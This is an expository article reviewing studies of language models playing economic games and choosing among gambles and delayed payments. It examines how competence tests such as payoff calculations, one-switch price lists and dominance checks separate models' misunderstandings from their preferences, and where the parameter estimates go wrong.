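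Other errors push the estimate up. A responder with an α of 0.3 should refuse $1 and accept $2. If the model doesn't subtract the offer and calculates that the proposer keeps the whole $10, it overestimates the gap between the two payoffs. It then refuses $2 and accepts $3, and the estimate rises from 0.33 to 0.75. The model appears to have an ordinary human level of envy, but most of it comes from the missing subtraction. The calculation field would reveal this error too, because the model would write that the other player receives $10.

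### What a correct calculation leaves open

LLaMa 2 13B passed the test and then refused every offer, so it had no switching point. Its envy parameter was very large because the formula grows without limit as *s* approaches half the pool. As proposer, it offered 56% of the pool on average. The model may have treated a refusal as a way to get a better offer, even though the prompt described no second round. Asking it what each player gets after a refusal, and whether the game continues, would test for this.

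The guilt parameter β has a different problem, in the estimate rather than the model. Ross and colleagues calculated it as one minus the average share that the language model offered. The table below applies that formula to the average offers they report. The spread is the standard deviation of a model's offers from the same pool.

| Proposer | Average share offered | Spread | Guilt by the formula |
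|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 21% | 0.38 |
| LLaMa 2 13B | 56% | 6% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 17% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 4% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 2% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 2% | 0.54 |

The ranking is backwards, because the model that offers most gets the lowest estimate of guilt, β, and a proposer who offered nothing would get a β of 1, the highest possible. Yet Ross and colleagues describe guilt as the tendency to offer more than necessary, and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* also associates a larger β with larger offers.

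Ross and colleagues took the formula from Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), who had the same people play several games, including an ultimatum game and a dictator game. The formula makes sense for the dictator game, where a person chooses between keeping the whole pool *P* and an equal split that gives each player *s*. Keeping everything is worth *P* − β*P* and the equal split is worth *s*, so a person who finds them equally good has a β of 1 − *s*/*P*. A low *s* means strong guilt, because the person would give up a lot of money to be equal. In the ultimatum game, *s* is the amount given away, so a low *s* means weak guilt.

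All six models offered about half, so reversing the formula would change their β only a little. Their β would be above the typical human range of 0.2 to 0.3 either way, so comparing them with people would not reveal the mistake, but the reversed formula would rank the models in the wrong order.

Even with a corrected formula, these offers would provide little information about guilt. If the proposer ignores the risk of refusal, each extra dollar it offers costs it a dollar and narrows the gap by two, which is worthwhile only if the guilt parameter β is above 0.5. The Fehr–Schmidt function therefore predicts an offer of either nothing or half, and a wide range of β values leads to the same offer. No amount of guilt explains an average of 62%, since a proposer who offers more than half loses money and ends up with less than the responder. Offers had to be in whole dollars, but always rounding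 an even split up would give an average of only about 54% over pools of $2 to $10. Some of GPT-3.5 Turbo's generosity must have another source, such as noise or a misunderstanding that the test did not detect.

Fear of refusal can also make a proposer offer more. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015) calculates the offers of a proposer who has 40 cents and doesn't care about fairness. If the proposer believes the responder's α is 0.5, it offers 10 cents, the smallest amount such a responder would accept. It offers 16 cents if it believes α is 2, and 17.78 cents if it believes α is 4. In a dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, the same proposer gives nothing.

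So the offer rises from 25% to 44% of the pool while the proposer's own preferences stay the same. The calculation test can't separate guilt from fear of refusal, because a proposer with either motive knows what each player will receive. A dictator game can separate them, and asking the model for the lowest offer it expects the other player to accept might too.

Ross and colleagues also varied the answer format. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, as proposer, changed its strategy significantly in any of the games. It had passed the calculation test, but a β fitted to its offers would partly reflect the answer format. The researchers cite the format comparison as evidence that adding the calculation field did not itself change how models played. However, the altered format they print removes the field for reasons and keeps the one for the calculation, so the comparison can't show how the models would play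 without a calculation.

### Asking about the rules, the history and the totals

Working out the payoffs in longer games takes more than one subtraction. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays a player more whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. When they play many rounds, each player also has to keep track of what happened in earlier rounds.

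Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo play 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Almost any sequence of moves is plausible in this game, so they could not tell from the moves alone whether a model had understood the rules. They also distrusted models' later explanations, because a model that has misread the rules can still invent reasons for its moves. Instead, they asked the models comprehension questions in every round of three games against opponents who played at random.

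Some questions were about the rules, such as the highest payoff in a round or a player's payoff for a given pair of moves. Others were about the history, such as what a player did in round 5 and how many points that earned. The rest were about totals, namely how often a player had cooperated and how many points that player had so far. The models mostly scored between 80% and 100%.

Llama 2's accuracy on questions about total points became nearly perfect when Fontana and colleagues put the running totals into the prompt. It had done much worse with an earlier prompt, which listed the past rounds and left the model to add up the points. Since the new prompt removed the need to add, the higher score shows only that the model could find a number in the prompt. That is enough for interpreting its moves as long as the game uses the same prompt.

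They also checked the models' behaviour. Defecting is the only sensible reply to an opponent who always defects, whatever one thinks of cooperation. Llama 2 began defecting after five to ten rounds. But when the prompt contained the full history, it soon began to cooperate again, and from about round 50 it always cooperated. With only the last ten rounds in the prompt, it kept defecting. The other two models played the same way with either history. Without this comparison, a researcher could easily have described Llama 2 as forgiving, when its cooperation depended on how much history the prompt contained. Comprehension questions may not reveal such a problem, because a model can find each fact when asked and still fail to use it when choosing a move.

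Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of questions in *Indirect tipping* to screen models for a naming game. In the game, two players each choose a word, and both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. The researchers gave 100 simulated players random memories of up to three past rounds and asked every possible question about them. The table shows the share of correct answers on four of the nine kinds of question.

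| Question | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for a given pair of words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Points in a given round | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| A player's total points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Times a player chose a given word | 97% | 93% | 76% | 68% |

The models had the most trouble with counting, although they never had to count past three. In many of the wrong answers, the model mixed up the two players or counted both players' uses of the word together. This is similar to swapping the shares in the ultimatum game. It could also matter in the naming game, where a model that mistakes its own past words for its partner's will overestimate how often the partner uses them, and may look stubborn when it is only trying to match.

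Flint and colleagues judged that all four models understood the prompt well, and used all of them. They did not set a pass mark. Under the 80% threshold that Ross and colleagues used, two of the four models would have failed on counting.

Qwen2.5-7B's perfect score on payoffs also needs careful interpretation. Finding the payoff for a given pair of choices only requires reading the right rule, and the same model was poor at calculating expected payoffs in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

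### Testing the parts of a harder game

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) breaks down the skills needed for a more complicated game, GovSim, in which five players share a resource such as a lake with up to 100 fish. Each month they decide privately how much to take, and whatever they leave doubles, up to 100. If the stock falls below 5, it collapses and the game ends. With 100 fish in the lake, the players can take 50 in total, or 10 each, without reducing next month's stock.

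Most of the models emptied the lake quickly. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for an average of 9.3 months out of 12, while the smallest models never got past the first month. A model may empty the lake out of greed or because it can't work out how much the group can safely take.

The researchers therefore wrote four tests of 150 problems each and compared each model's accuracy with how long it had sustained the resource. The last column gives the share of the variation in survival time across models explained by accuracy on each test.

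| What the test asks of the model | Share of differences in survival |
|---|---|
| Understand the rules and reason simply about them | 69% |
| Choose a sustainable amount when deciding alone | 92% |
| Calculate the safe limit, assuming everyone takes the same | 76% |
| Calculate the safe limit, with its own guess about the others | 82% |

The sustainable-choice test is the best predictor of survival but the weakest test of competence, because a greedy model that knew the safe limit exactly would still fail it. No model chose the sustainable amount more than 30% of the time on this test. The two calculation tests are better at separating ability from willingness, and their scores also correlate closely with survival. However, all these correlations are across models, and more capable models tend to do better at everything.

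An experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence. The researchers added a sentence to each player's memory giving the safe limit and warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more. Average survival time rose by four months. The models' instructions and goals had not changed, so much of the earlier overfishing probably happened because the models failed to foresee its consequences. The added sentence may also have hinted at how the researchers wanted the models to behave, and a version that gave the limit without the warning would help separate the two effects.

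Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, ran a more basic test of whether a model prefers more points to fewer. They described three options worth 5, 10 and 20 points and measured the probability each model assigned to the word "best" as a description of each option. They changed the labels, values and order so that a model could not do well by favouring a label or a position. They then repeated the test with "worst", which should reverse the ranking.

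Only five of 19 models tended to rate the more valuable options higher, even though Roberts and colleagues required a correlation of only 0.3 between points and ratings. One of the five, Phi-2, was inconsistent between "best" and "worst". Smaller models tended to respond to the labels. If a model has no clear preference for 20 points over 5, cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma can't show that it gave up points for someone else's sake.

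The four remaining models then faced two prisoner's dilemmas, one about sharing an air conditioner and one about sharing a life-support system. Three strongly preferred to cooperate over the air conditioner, but all four leaned towards self-interest over life support. Roberts and colleagues compare this with people, who also cooperate less when the stakes are high. The screening supports that interpretation because it ruled out models that ignore value, but it involved no second player and no arithmetic. Mistral was one of the two steadiest models in this screening, while Mistral 7B Instruct failed the ultimatum test in both roles.

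### Knowing the payoffs and reasoning about an opponent

In the ultimatum game, the responder moves last and needs only its own options and their results. When both players choose at once, a player who knows every payoff still has to work out what the other will do. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this with a version of matching pennies, in which the row player wants the two choices to match and the column player wants them to differ. The prompt listed the earnings of both players for every outcome. This is one version of the game, with the row player's earnings first in each cell:

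| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

Top gives the row player a chance at $80, but a column player who expects Top will play Right, leaving the row player with $10. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, the row player chooses Top exactly half the time, so the column player averages $15 from either Left or Right. The column player chooses Left only one time in eight, which makes Top and Bottom equally good for the row player. Raising the $80 prize would change how often the column player chooses Left, but the row player would still choose Top half the time.

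Foster gave this game to six models from 2026, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and had them reason before answering. As row player, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In the original experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of people chose Top. The prompt supplied the payoffs, so the models did not need to calculate them. They responded to their own large prize and seem to have given too little thought to how it would affect the other player.

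Choosing Top can still be the right choice. As column player, GPT-6 Luna chose Left 23.1% of the time, nearly twice as often as in equilibrium. Against that opponent, Top earns about $26 on average and Bottom about $18, so a row player who correctly expects this should choose Top every time. To tell whether a model that departs from equilibrium has reasoned badly, a researcher would also need to know what it expected the other player to do. The departure does make the model predictable, however, and an opponent who learns the pattern can exploit it.

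Results that match the equilibrium can also be misleading. When the large prize was only $20, the models nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first, and Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 of its replies. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the row player's choices averaged about half Top and half Bottom, as the theory predicts.

A model might also choose the right strategy and fail to carry it out. Foster tested this separately by removing the opponent and the prizes and telling the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one in four. None of the models could do this reliably by itself. They did much better with a random number generator, but most remained exploitable in the game itself. Randomising therefore needs its own competence test, and passing it doesn't show that the model will choose a good strategy.

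Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, looked at how many steps ahead a model reasons. In one of their games, two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player, who doesn't think about the other player, asks for 70. A level-1 player expects this and asks for 68, a level-2 player expects 68 and asks for 66, and so on.

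The researchers told four models how deeply the opponent reasoned and checked whether they reasoned exactly one step further. Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro asked for the right amount in roughly 90% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 49%, although it was within one level of the right answer 99% of the time. Its written reasoning showed that it stopped one step too early against more sophisticated opponents, even though each step was nearly always a correct reply to the one before. Claude would have passed a payoff test, yet its requests were too high about half the time, and a researcher could have mistaken this error for greed.

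In another condition, Zhang and Sarkar gave the models 30 of the opponent's past moves and no description. Accuracy stayed at 80% or more in the game above but fell below 3% in a bargaining game in which each player demands between 1 and 20. They conclude that models are much worse at inferring an opponent's level from its play.

The scoring may explain part of that collapse. If the two demands in this game add up to more than 20, the lower one still earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. A level-1 opponent is supposed to demand 19, so the researchers counted only 18 as a correct reply. But they had added noise to the past moves, and by their formula such an opponent demands 19 only about 40% of the time and usually asks for less. If it keeps playing that way, a demand of 18 earns about 6 on average and a demand of 15 earns more than 10, so a model that correctly inferred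 the opponent's behavior from the past moves and chose the most profitable reply would have scored zero.

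## Testing whether choices among gambles are consistent within one answer

In the gambling game, Ross and colleagues checked whether all the choices in a single answer could come from one valuation of the gamble.

The prompt sets a gamble against seven sure outcomes. In the example that Ross and colleagues print, the gamble is a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, and the sure outcomes are losses between $50 and $100. Next to each sure loss, the model writes "accept" to take it or "reject" to play the gamble instead. This is a price list, because the sure loss grows from row to row while the gamble stays the same. Here are two answers a model might give:

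| Sure loss | Consistent answer | Inconsistent answer |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | accept | accept |
| $52.60 | accept | accept |
| $56.41 | accept | reject |
| $62.01 | accept | accept |
| $70.23 | accept | accept |
| $82.29 | reject | reject |
| $100.00 | reject | reject |

Researchers use the list to find the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that it treats as equal in value to the gamble. A model that gives the consistent answer chooses a sure loss of $70.23 over the gamble, but chooses the gamble over a sure loss of $82.29, so its certainty equivalent is a loss between those two amounts. The gamble loses $95 on average, so this model is risk seeking.

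No certainty equivalent fits the inconsistent answer. The model chooses the gamble over the sure loss of $56.41 but chooses the sure loss of $70.23 over the same gamble, so its choices rank the gamble as both better than losing $56.41 and worse than losing $70.23.

Ross and colleagues count an answer as valid if the highest amount the model rejects is below the lowest amount it accepts, with losses written as negative numbers. So as losses grow, the model may switch at most once, from accepting to rejecting.

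The fit that follows needs a single switching point because it takes one certainty equivalent from each of 56 gambles. Ross and colleagues use the version of prospect theory that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1992. It values a gain of *x* dollars at *x*^α and a loss of *x* dollars at −λ*x*^β, and it replaces each probability *p* with a weight:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^φ / (*p*^φ + (1 − *p*)^φ)^(1/φ)

The exponents α and β, which are unrelated to the envy and guilt parameters, measure how quickly additional dollars lose their impact. An α below 1 means risk aversion for gains, and a β below 1 means risk seeking for losses. The loss-aversion parameter λ measures how much more a loss weighs than a gain of the same size. φ measures how far the chooser distorts probabilities, with one value for gains and another for losses. For example, if φ is 0.6 and α is 1, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 19%,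 so a 10% chance of $50 is worth $9.40 instead of $5. The inconsistent answer above would give the regression two possible values for the same gamble, losses of about $54 and $76, with no reason to choose either.

Seven models failed the test because they too often rejected sure outcomes that were better than others they accepted. For GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which passed, the fitted function explained 99% and 92% of the variation in certainty equivalents. But Ross and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes acted against its stated strategy and took more risk than usual when the gamble involved losses. The one-switch test can't detect this, because it doesn't compare the choices with the reason the model gives for them.

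### What the one-switch test can detect

Seven rows with two possible replies each give 128 answers, of which only eight are consistent, one for each number of acceptances from zero to seven. A model that picks each reply at random therefore passes about 6% of the time, far below the 80% that Ross and colleagues required.

But a model that always writes "accept" or always writes "reject" passes every time. The top and bottom rows of the list can expose both patterns. A sure loss of $50 is as good as the gamble's best outcome, so a model that understands the options should accept it. A sure loss of $100 is as bad as the gamble's worst outcome, so the model should reject it. Economists call such a row a dominance check because one option is at least as good as the other whatever happens, so preferring the other shows an error. Ross and colleagues did not score these rows separately, although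 they could have without collecting more data.

For several ways of answering, the table below gives the share of answers that would pass. In the last two rows, the model has a true switching point in the middle of the list but sometimes writes the wrong word.

| How the model answers | Passes the one-switch test | Also passes both dominance checks |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin in every row | 6% | 5% |
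| Always writes "accept" | 100% | 0% |
| Picks one of the eight consistent answers at random | 100% | 75% |
| Ignores the minus signs | 0% | 0% |
| Swaps the two probabilities | 100% | 100% |
| Makes errors in 5% of all rows | 78% | 78% |
| Makes errors only in the two rows nearest its switching point, 20% of the time in each | 96% | 96% |

A model that ignores the minus signs treats the losses as gains. It rejects the small sure amounts and accepts the large ones, so it switches in the wrong direction and fails the test. A model that swaps the probabilities is harder to catch. It calculates the gamble's average loss as $55, so if it is risk neutral, it accepts the first two sure losses and rejects the rest. It passes the test every time, and a researcher would conclude that it is risk-seeking, because it seems to prefer an average loss of $95 to a certain loss of $56.41.

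The test can also fail a model that makes few mistakes. A model with a 5% error rate on each row gets all seven rows right in about 70% of its answers. In another 8%, the errors only move the switching point, usually by one row, so the answer still passes. The total pass rate is therefore 78%, just short of the 80% mark. To reach that mark, the model would need an error rate below about 4.4%.

The same 80% mark is easier to reach in the ultimatum game, where each answer contains only one short calculation, and harder to reach with a longer list. In a ten-row list, a model with a 5% error rate per row would give a consistent answer only 67% of the time. Researchers can therefore compare pass rates from lists of different lengths only after converting them into error rates per row.

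In practice, errors are probably more common near the switching point, where the two options are almost equally good, and the test misses most of these errors. In the last row of the table, the model passes easily even though 32% of its answers put the switching point one row away from where it should be.

A consistent answer can also be imprecise. The sure losses are $2.60 apart at the top of the list and $17.71 apart at the bottom, and the gamble's expected value of −$95 falls in the widest gap, between losses of $82.29 and $100. Any model whose certainty equivalent lies in that gap, including a risk-neutral one, accepts every sure loss except the last. A researcher who took the midpoint of the gap would estimate a loss of about $91 and describe a risk-neutral model as slightly risk seeking.

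### Calculating the expected value

The prompt also gives the gamble's expected value, −$95, so a model can pass the test without being able to calculate it. It only needs to compare each sure loss with −$95 or with any other fixed number.

Stating the expected value may also affect the preferences that researchers find. A model that always picks the option with the higher stated value will look perfectly risk neutral. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did not distort probabilities for gains, and the stated expected value may be part of the reason. But it can't have determined every choice, because GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities for losses more than people do. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same instructions for gambles in dollars, including the line with the expected value, but left that line out for gambles in tokens, an invented currency.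 To test whether a model can calculate the expected value, a researcher could remove the line and ask for the value in a separate prompt.

A consistency test is still needed when a theory fits a model's choices well. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares several ways of explaining how nine language models chose between gambles and sure amounts, and finds that prospect theory fits best for eight of them. Yet some of the models' choices depended little on expected value. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble 32% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 23% of the time when it had the lower one. GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time when it had the lower expected value. Such choices may reflect real attitudes to risk or a failure to work out what the gambles were worth. Whichever is true, the fit produced a loss-aversion parameter for every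 model, ranging from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that gains and losses count equally.

Dominance checks don't test the calculation either, because they require no multiplication. Current models seem to pass them easily. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models almost never chose an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk. They also ranked the investments consistently, so a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C.

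When Buchanan and Foster moved an investment to a different position in the menu, the value a model placed on it could change. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the others could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. These shifts affected the choice only when the options were nearly equal in value. Options are always nearly equal around a switching point, so their order could move a certainty equivalent even in a model that passes every dominance check. Ross and colleagues varied the order and labels of the options, and saw no change of strategy in the gambling game.

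### When people switch back and forth

People fail the one-switch test too. Bruner (2007), in *Multiple Switching Behavior in Multiple Price Lists*, found multiple switching in 13.3% of cases with one kind of price list and 25.8% with another. A single language model that gave the same answers to the second list would be consistent in at most 74% of them, below the 80% mark.

Much of this switching depended on the instructions more than on the gambles. When Bruner began by reading out a script stressing that only one of the decisions would determine what a person earned, multiple switching fell to 2.3% and 6.7%. People who think that every row will count have a reason to mix safe and risky choices, because doing so spreads their risk. Ross and colleagues' prompt doesn't specify whether one row counts or all seven. Some of the models that failed might have done better if one more sentence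 had explained this, though nobody seems to have tried it.

Economists can drop people who switch more than once, prevent them from doing so, or include their errors in the analysis. Dropping them is the simplest, and Ross and colleagues did the equivalent by dropping whole models. But this may leave an unrepresentative sample, since Andersson and colleagues found that people with lower cognitive ability make noisier choices. It also doesn't remove all the errors. For the model with a 5% error rate, about one in ten of the answers that pass still has the wrong switching point.

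Researchers can prevent multiple switching by asking people only for the row where they would switch from one option to the other. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, recommend a slider for this, because price lists are demanding and people may make mistakes or give up. But a slider makes every answer consistent, even one given by moving it at random, so researchers can no longer use inconsistency as evidence of confusion.

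Mikaelson and colleagues chose to include the errors. They put each row to the model separately, without mentioning any others, and repeated it many times (50 times per row in their tests of stability). Then they fitted a curve to the share of replies that took the sure amount *x*:

Pr(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*)))

The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%, which is −*b*₀/*b*₁. With this method, an occasional error flattens the curve but does not invalidate a whole answer. The curve still needs a consistency check, since the model should take the sure amount more often as that amount rises. Mikaelson and colleagues withheld results that failed this check.

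Only one of the nine models, Qwen3-8B, failed the consistency test in the token experiments. It had been asked to choose on behalf of another AI system, and told that the tokens would determine how strongly that system's future responses would be steered towards being helpful. Qwen's certainty equivalent for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average appeared to be about 4.1 tokens lower than for the same gamble without this consequence. This would have been the largest effect in the experiment, but Qwen's choices did not move steadily towards the sure amount as that amount rose, so the difference had no clear meaning.

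In another experiment, Qwen took the sure amount, however small, in every row for some of the gambles. Ross and colleagues' test would have passed these answers, but Mikaelson and colleagues excluded them because the curve has to cross 50% somewhere within the list.

Asking about each row separately can change the choices. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* that online workers chose a gamble over a sure payment more often when the choice was part of a list. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent for a gamble worth 10 tokens differed by about 1.5 tokens between the list and the separate questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 showed no difference.

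### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A model's answers can each be internally consistent and still contradict one another. The best-known human example is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described in 1971. When offered either an 80% chance of $7.50 or a 20% chance of $30, each worth $6 on average, people often choose the first gamble but put a higher price on the second when asked to price both. A researcher would infer from the choices that these people are cautious, but from the prices that they like risk.

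A 2026 experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for this pattern. It used 28 pairs of gambles like the one above and eight more pairs as dominance checks. For each pair, the model chose between the two gambles, gave a selling price for the safer one and gave a selling price for the riskier one, each in a separate call with no memory of the others. The experiment repeated each call ten times for every combination of three prompt wordings and the lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

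The experiment measured how often a choice and a pair of prices would disagree. Let *c* be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble, and *v* the chance that the model prices the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

*c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*

For example, if a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 59%. These were the average results for the main wording:

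| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest rate compatible with the answers | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The rate of 48.4% means little by itself, because a model that chose and priced gambles at random would score 50%. But random answers would produce both kinds of disagreement equally often, whereas the models showed the classic human pattern about four times as often as its opposite.

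The bottom row of the table also helps to separate noise from real disagreement. It shows the average gap between *c* and *v*, which is the disagreement that would remain even if choices and prices were matched as favourably as possible. Higher reasoning settings reduced total disagreement by about 18 percentage points but this minimum by only 7, so most of the improvement came from models giving more uniform answers, and the rest from choices and prices moving closer together.

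Even a large gap between *c* and *v* doesn't prove that a model's preferences are unstable, because choices and prices may contain different amounts of noise. Under the weakest assumptions that O'Donoghue and colleagues consider, stable preferences only require the two shares to be on the same side of 50%. A model that chooses the safer gamble 90% of the time and prices it higher 55% of the time meets this condition, although its inconsistency rate is 46%. In the example with 80% and 35%, the shares are on opposite sides, so noise of this kind can't explain the disagreement. Counting the cases with shares on opposite sides would be a better test of stability, but when a share is near 50%, ten repetitions are too few to show reliably which side it is on.

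The models made few errors on the dominance checks. The experimenter takes this as evidence that they could compare gambles in general, and that the trouble arises when one gamble has the better odds and the other the better prize. The result makes gross confusion unlikely, but it doesn't show that the models worked out the expected values in the harder pairs, since a dominance check doesn't require that calculation.

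One possible explanation is that a choice draws attention to the odds, while a request for a dollar price draws attention to the size of the prize. The models may also have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversals, or may switch between several ways of answering, each consistent by itself. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Work on people suggests a way to test whether the inconsistency comes from the difficulty of expressing a gamble's value in dollars. When Shubatt and Yang had people value gambles in chances of winning instead, people valued the safer gambles more highly on average, in line with their choices, and the overall reversal disappeared. If the same happened with language models, that difficulty would probably be the cause.

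A provider's reasoning setting may change several things at once, so the experiment can't show that longer reasoning caused the improvement. On average, the models wrote about ten times as much at the highest setting, but Gemini became more consistent without writing more. Each call also started afresh, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would contradict itself within one conversation, as people do within one session. The author proposes a study of this, and another with less familiar gambles to test whether the models recognise the famous examples.

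Similar contradictions appear when models estimate how much a user values ordinary goods. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares models' answers about the price a user would pay for a single item with their answers about the price change that would make two offers equally attractive. If a model estimates that the user would pay $12 for one item and $8 for another, it should also answer that a $4 difference in price makes them equally attractive. The two sets of answers did not agree.

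## Testing whether the model understands money now and money later

Money now is usually worth more than the same amount later, because its owner can save it and earn interest. Economists call this the time value of money. If a bank pays 5% a year, $100 today becomes $105 in a year, so a saver has no reason to prefer one to the other.

People may also want money sooner for other reasons, such as an urgent bill or plain impatience. The discount rate measures how quickly money loses value to a chooser as the wait gets longer. In the waiting game, Ross and colleagues offered models choices such as $920 now or $1,000 in a month. Someone who takes the $920 turns down a return of 8.7% in a single month. Over a year, that monthly return would multiply money by

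(1,000 / 920)^12 ≈ 2.72

so the choice implies an annual discount rate of at least 172%. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, cite a number of studies that estimated people's annual rates, and all the estimates were below 100%.

This calculation assumes that money loses the same percentage of its value every month. Many experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with value falling quickly at first and more slowly later. Ross and colleagues therefore fitted the formula

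*U*(*x*, *d*) = *x* / (1 + *kd*)

where *x* is the amount, *d* the delay and *k* the discount rate. A chooser who finds $920 now and $1,000 in a month equally good has a *k* of 0.087 per month. The table shows what $1,000 would be worth today to that chooser under each assumption.

| Delay | Hyperbolic formula | Constant monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $920 | $920 |
| 1 year | $489 | $368 |
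| 10 years | $87 | $0.05 |
| 50 years | $19 | almost nothing |

### The waiting game

Each prompt in the waiting game gives the model a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller amount now, as low as $0. Ross and colleagues used 217 combinations of amount and delay. For each delay, they looked for the immediate amount at which the model switched from mostly waiting to mostly taking the money now. That amount is what the delayed $1,000 is worth to the model today.

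To pass the competence test, a model must value the $1,000 less as the delay grows and always prefer some money to none. It fails, for example, if it treats $1,000 in 20 years as equal to $50 now but $1,000 in 50 years as equal to $100 now.

Of the six models that failed, LLaMa 2 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct failed because their valuations did not fall steadily with delay. The other four, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1, LLaMa 2 13B and LLaMa 2 70B, preferred $0 now to a positive amount later. Impatience can't explain that preference, because the formula gives a delayed $1,000 a value above zero however large *k* is.

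Goli and Singh's experiments suggest how GPT-3.5 came to make this mistake. The experiments offered it 1,000 tokens in a month or more tokens later, with annual returns for waiting of 5% to 200%. At 200%, it would receive 27,000 tokens for waiting another three years. The probability that GPT-3.5 waited depended on the length of the delay but not on the size of the reward. It did respond to the amounts when both options had the same date.

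GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have compared dates first, and amounts only if the dates were equal. Economists call this a lexicographic preference. A model that follows this rule will take $0 now over any later sum. It could still pass a dominance check in which both payments arrive on the same day, so that check alone would not show whether its choices can tell us anything about a discount rate.

In Goli and Singh's study, GPT-4 responded to the size of the reward. It was less patient than people, but became more patient when asked to explain its reasoning first. Both models in the study were also more patient in languages that don't require a future tense, such as German and Mandarin, although the arithmetic is the same in every language.

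Ross and colleagues fitted the hyperbolic formula to the three models that passed their test. It explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's valuations and 97% in GPT-4 Turbo's, but only 57% in Gemini 1.0 Pro's. A model can pass with such a poor fit because the test only requires its valuations to fall as the delay grows. For example, a model could value the $1,000 at $900 if it arrived in one year, $850 in five years and $20 in ten, and no single *k* would come close to all three. Gemini's *k* is therefore a poor summary of its choices, and comparing it with a human *k* means little.

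All three models discounted the future more steeply than people. Changing the order and labels of the options also shifted GPT-4 Turbo's choices slightly.

### Patience or the market interest rate

Economists have a more basic objection to treating such choices as evidence of patience. Someone who can borrow and save should compare the offer with the market interest rate, however patient they are.

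Suppose the rate for both borrowing and saving is 5% a year. An impatient person who wants to spend money today should still choose $1,000 in a month over $920 now. They can borrow $996 today and repay the loan with the $1,000, which gives them $76 more to spend today than the $920 offer. A patient person offered $998 now or $1,000 in a month should take the $998, because it will grow to $1,002 in a savings account by then. Both people should take the money now only if it is more than about $996. Their patience should affect when they spend the money but not which offer they take.

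In practice, borrowing usually costs more than saving earns, so a person's patience can affect the right choice. If a person can save at 3% and borrow at 20%, $1,000 in a year is worth between $833 and $971 today. They should wait if the immediate offer is below $833 and take it if it is above $971. How much they want the money now matters only if the offer is between those amounts.

The objection is harder to settle for a language model, which has no bank account and nothing to spend the money on. In their prompt, Ross and colleagues don't mention an interest rate or say whether the model can borrow. They acknowledge that no rational discount rate is universally agreed, because it depends on economic conditions such as interest rates, but they still describe the models' discounting as much more irrational than rational. That description is reasonable for a choice that implies a rate of 172%,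 if the model has access to ordinary credit.

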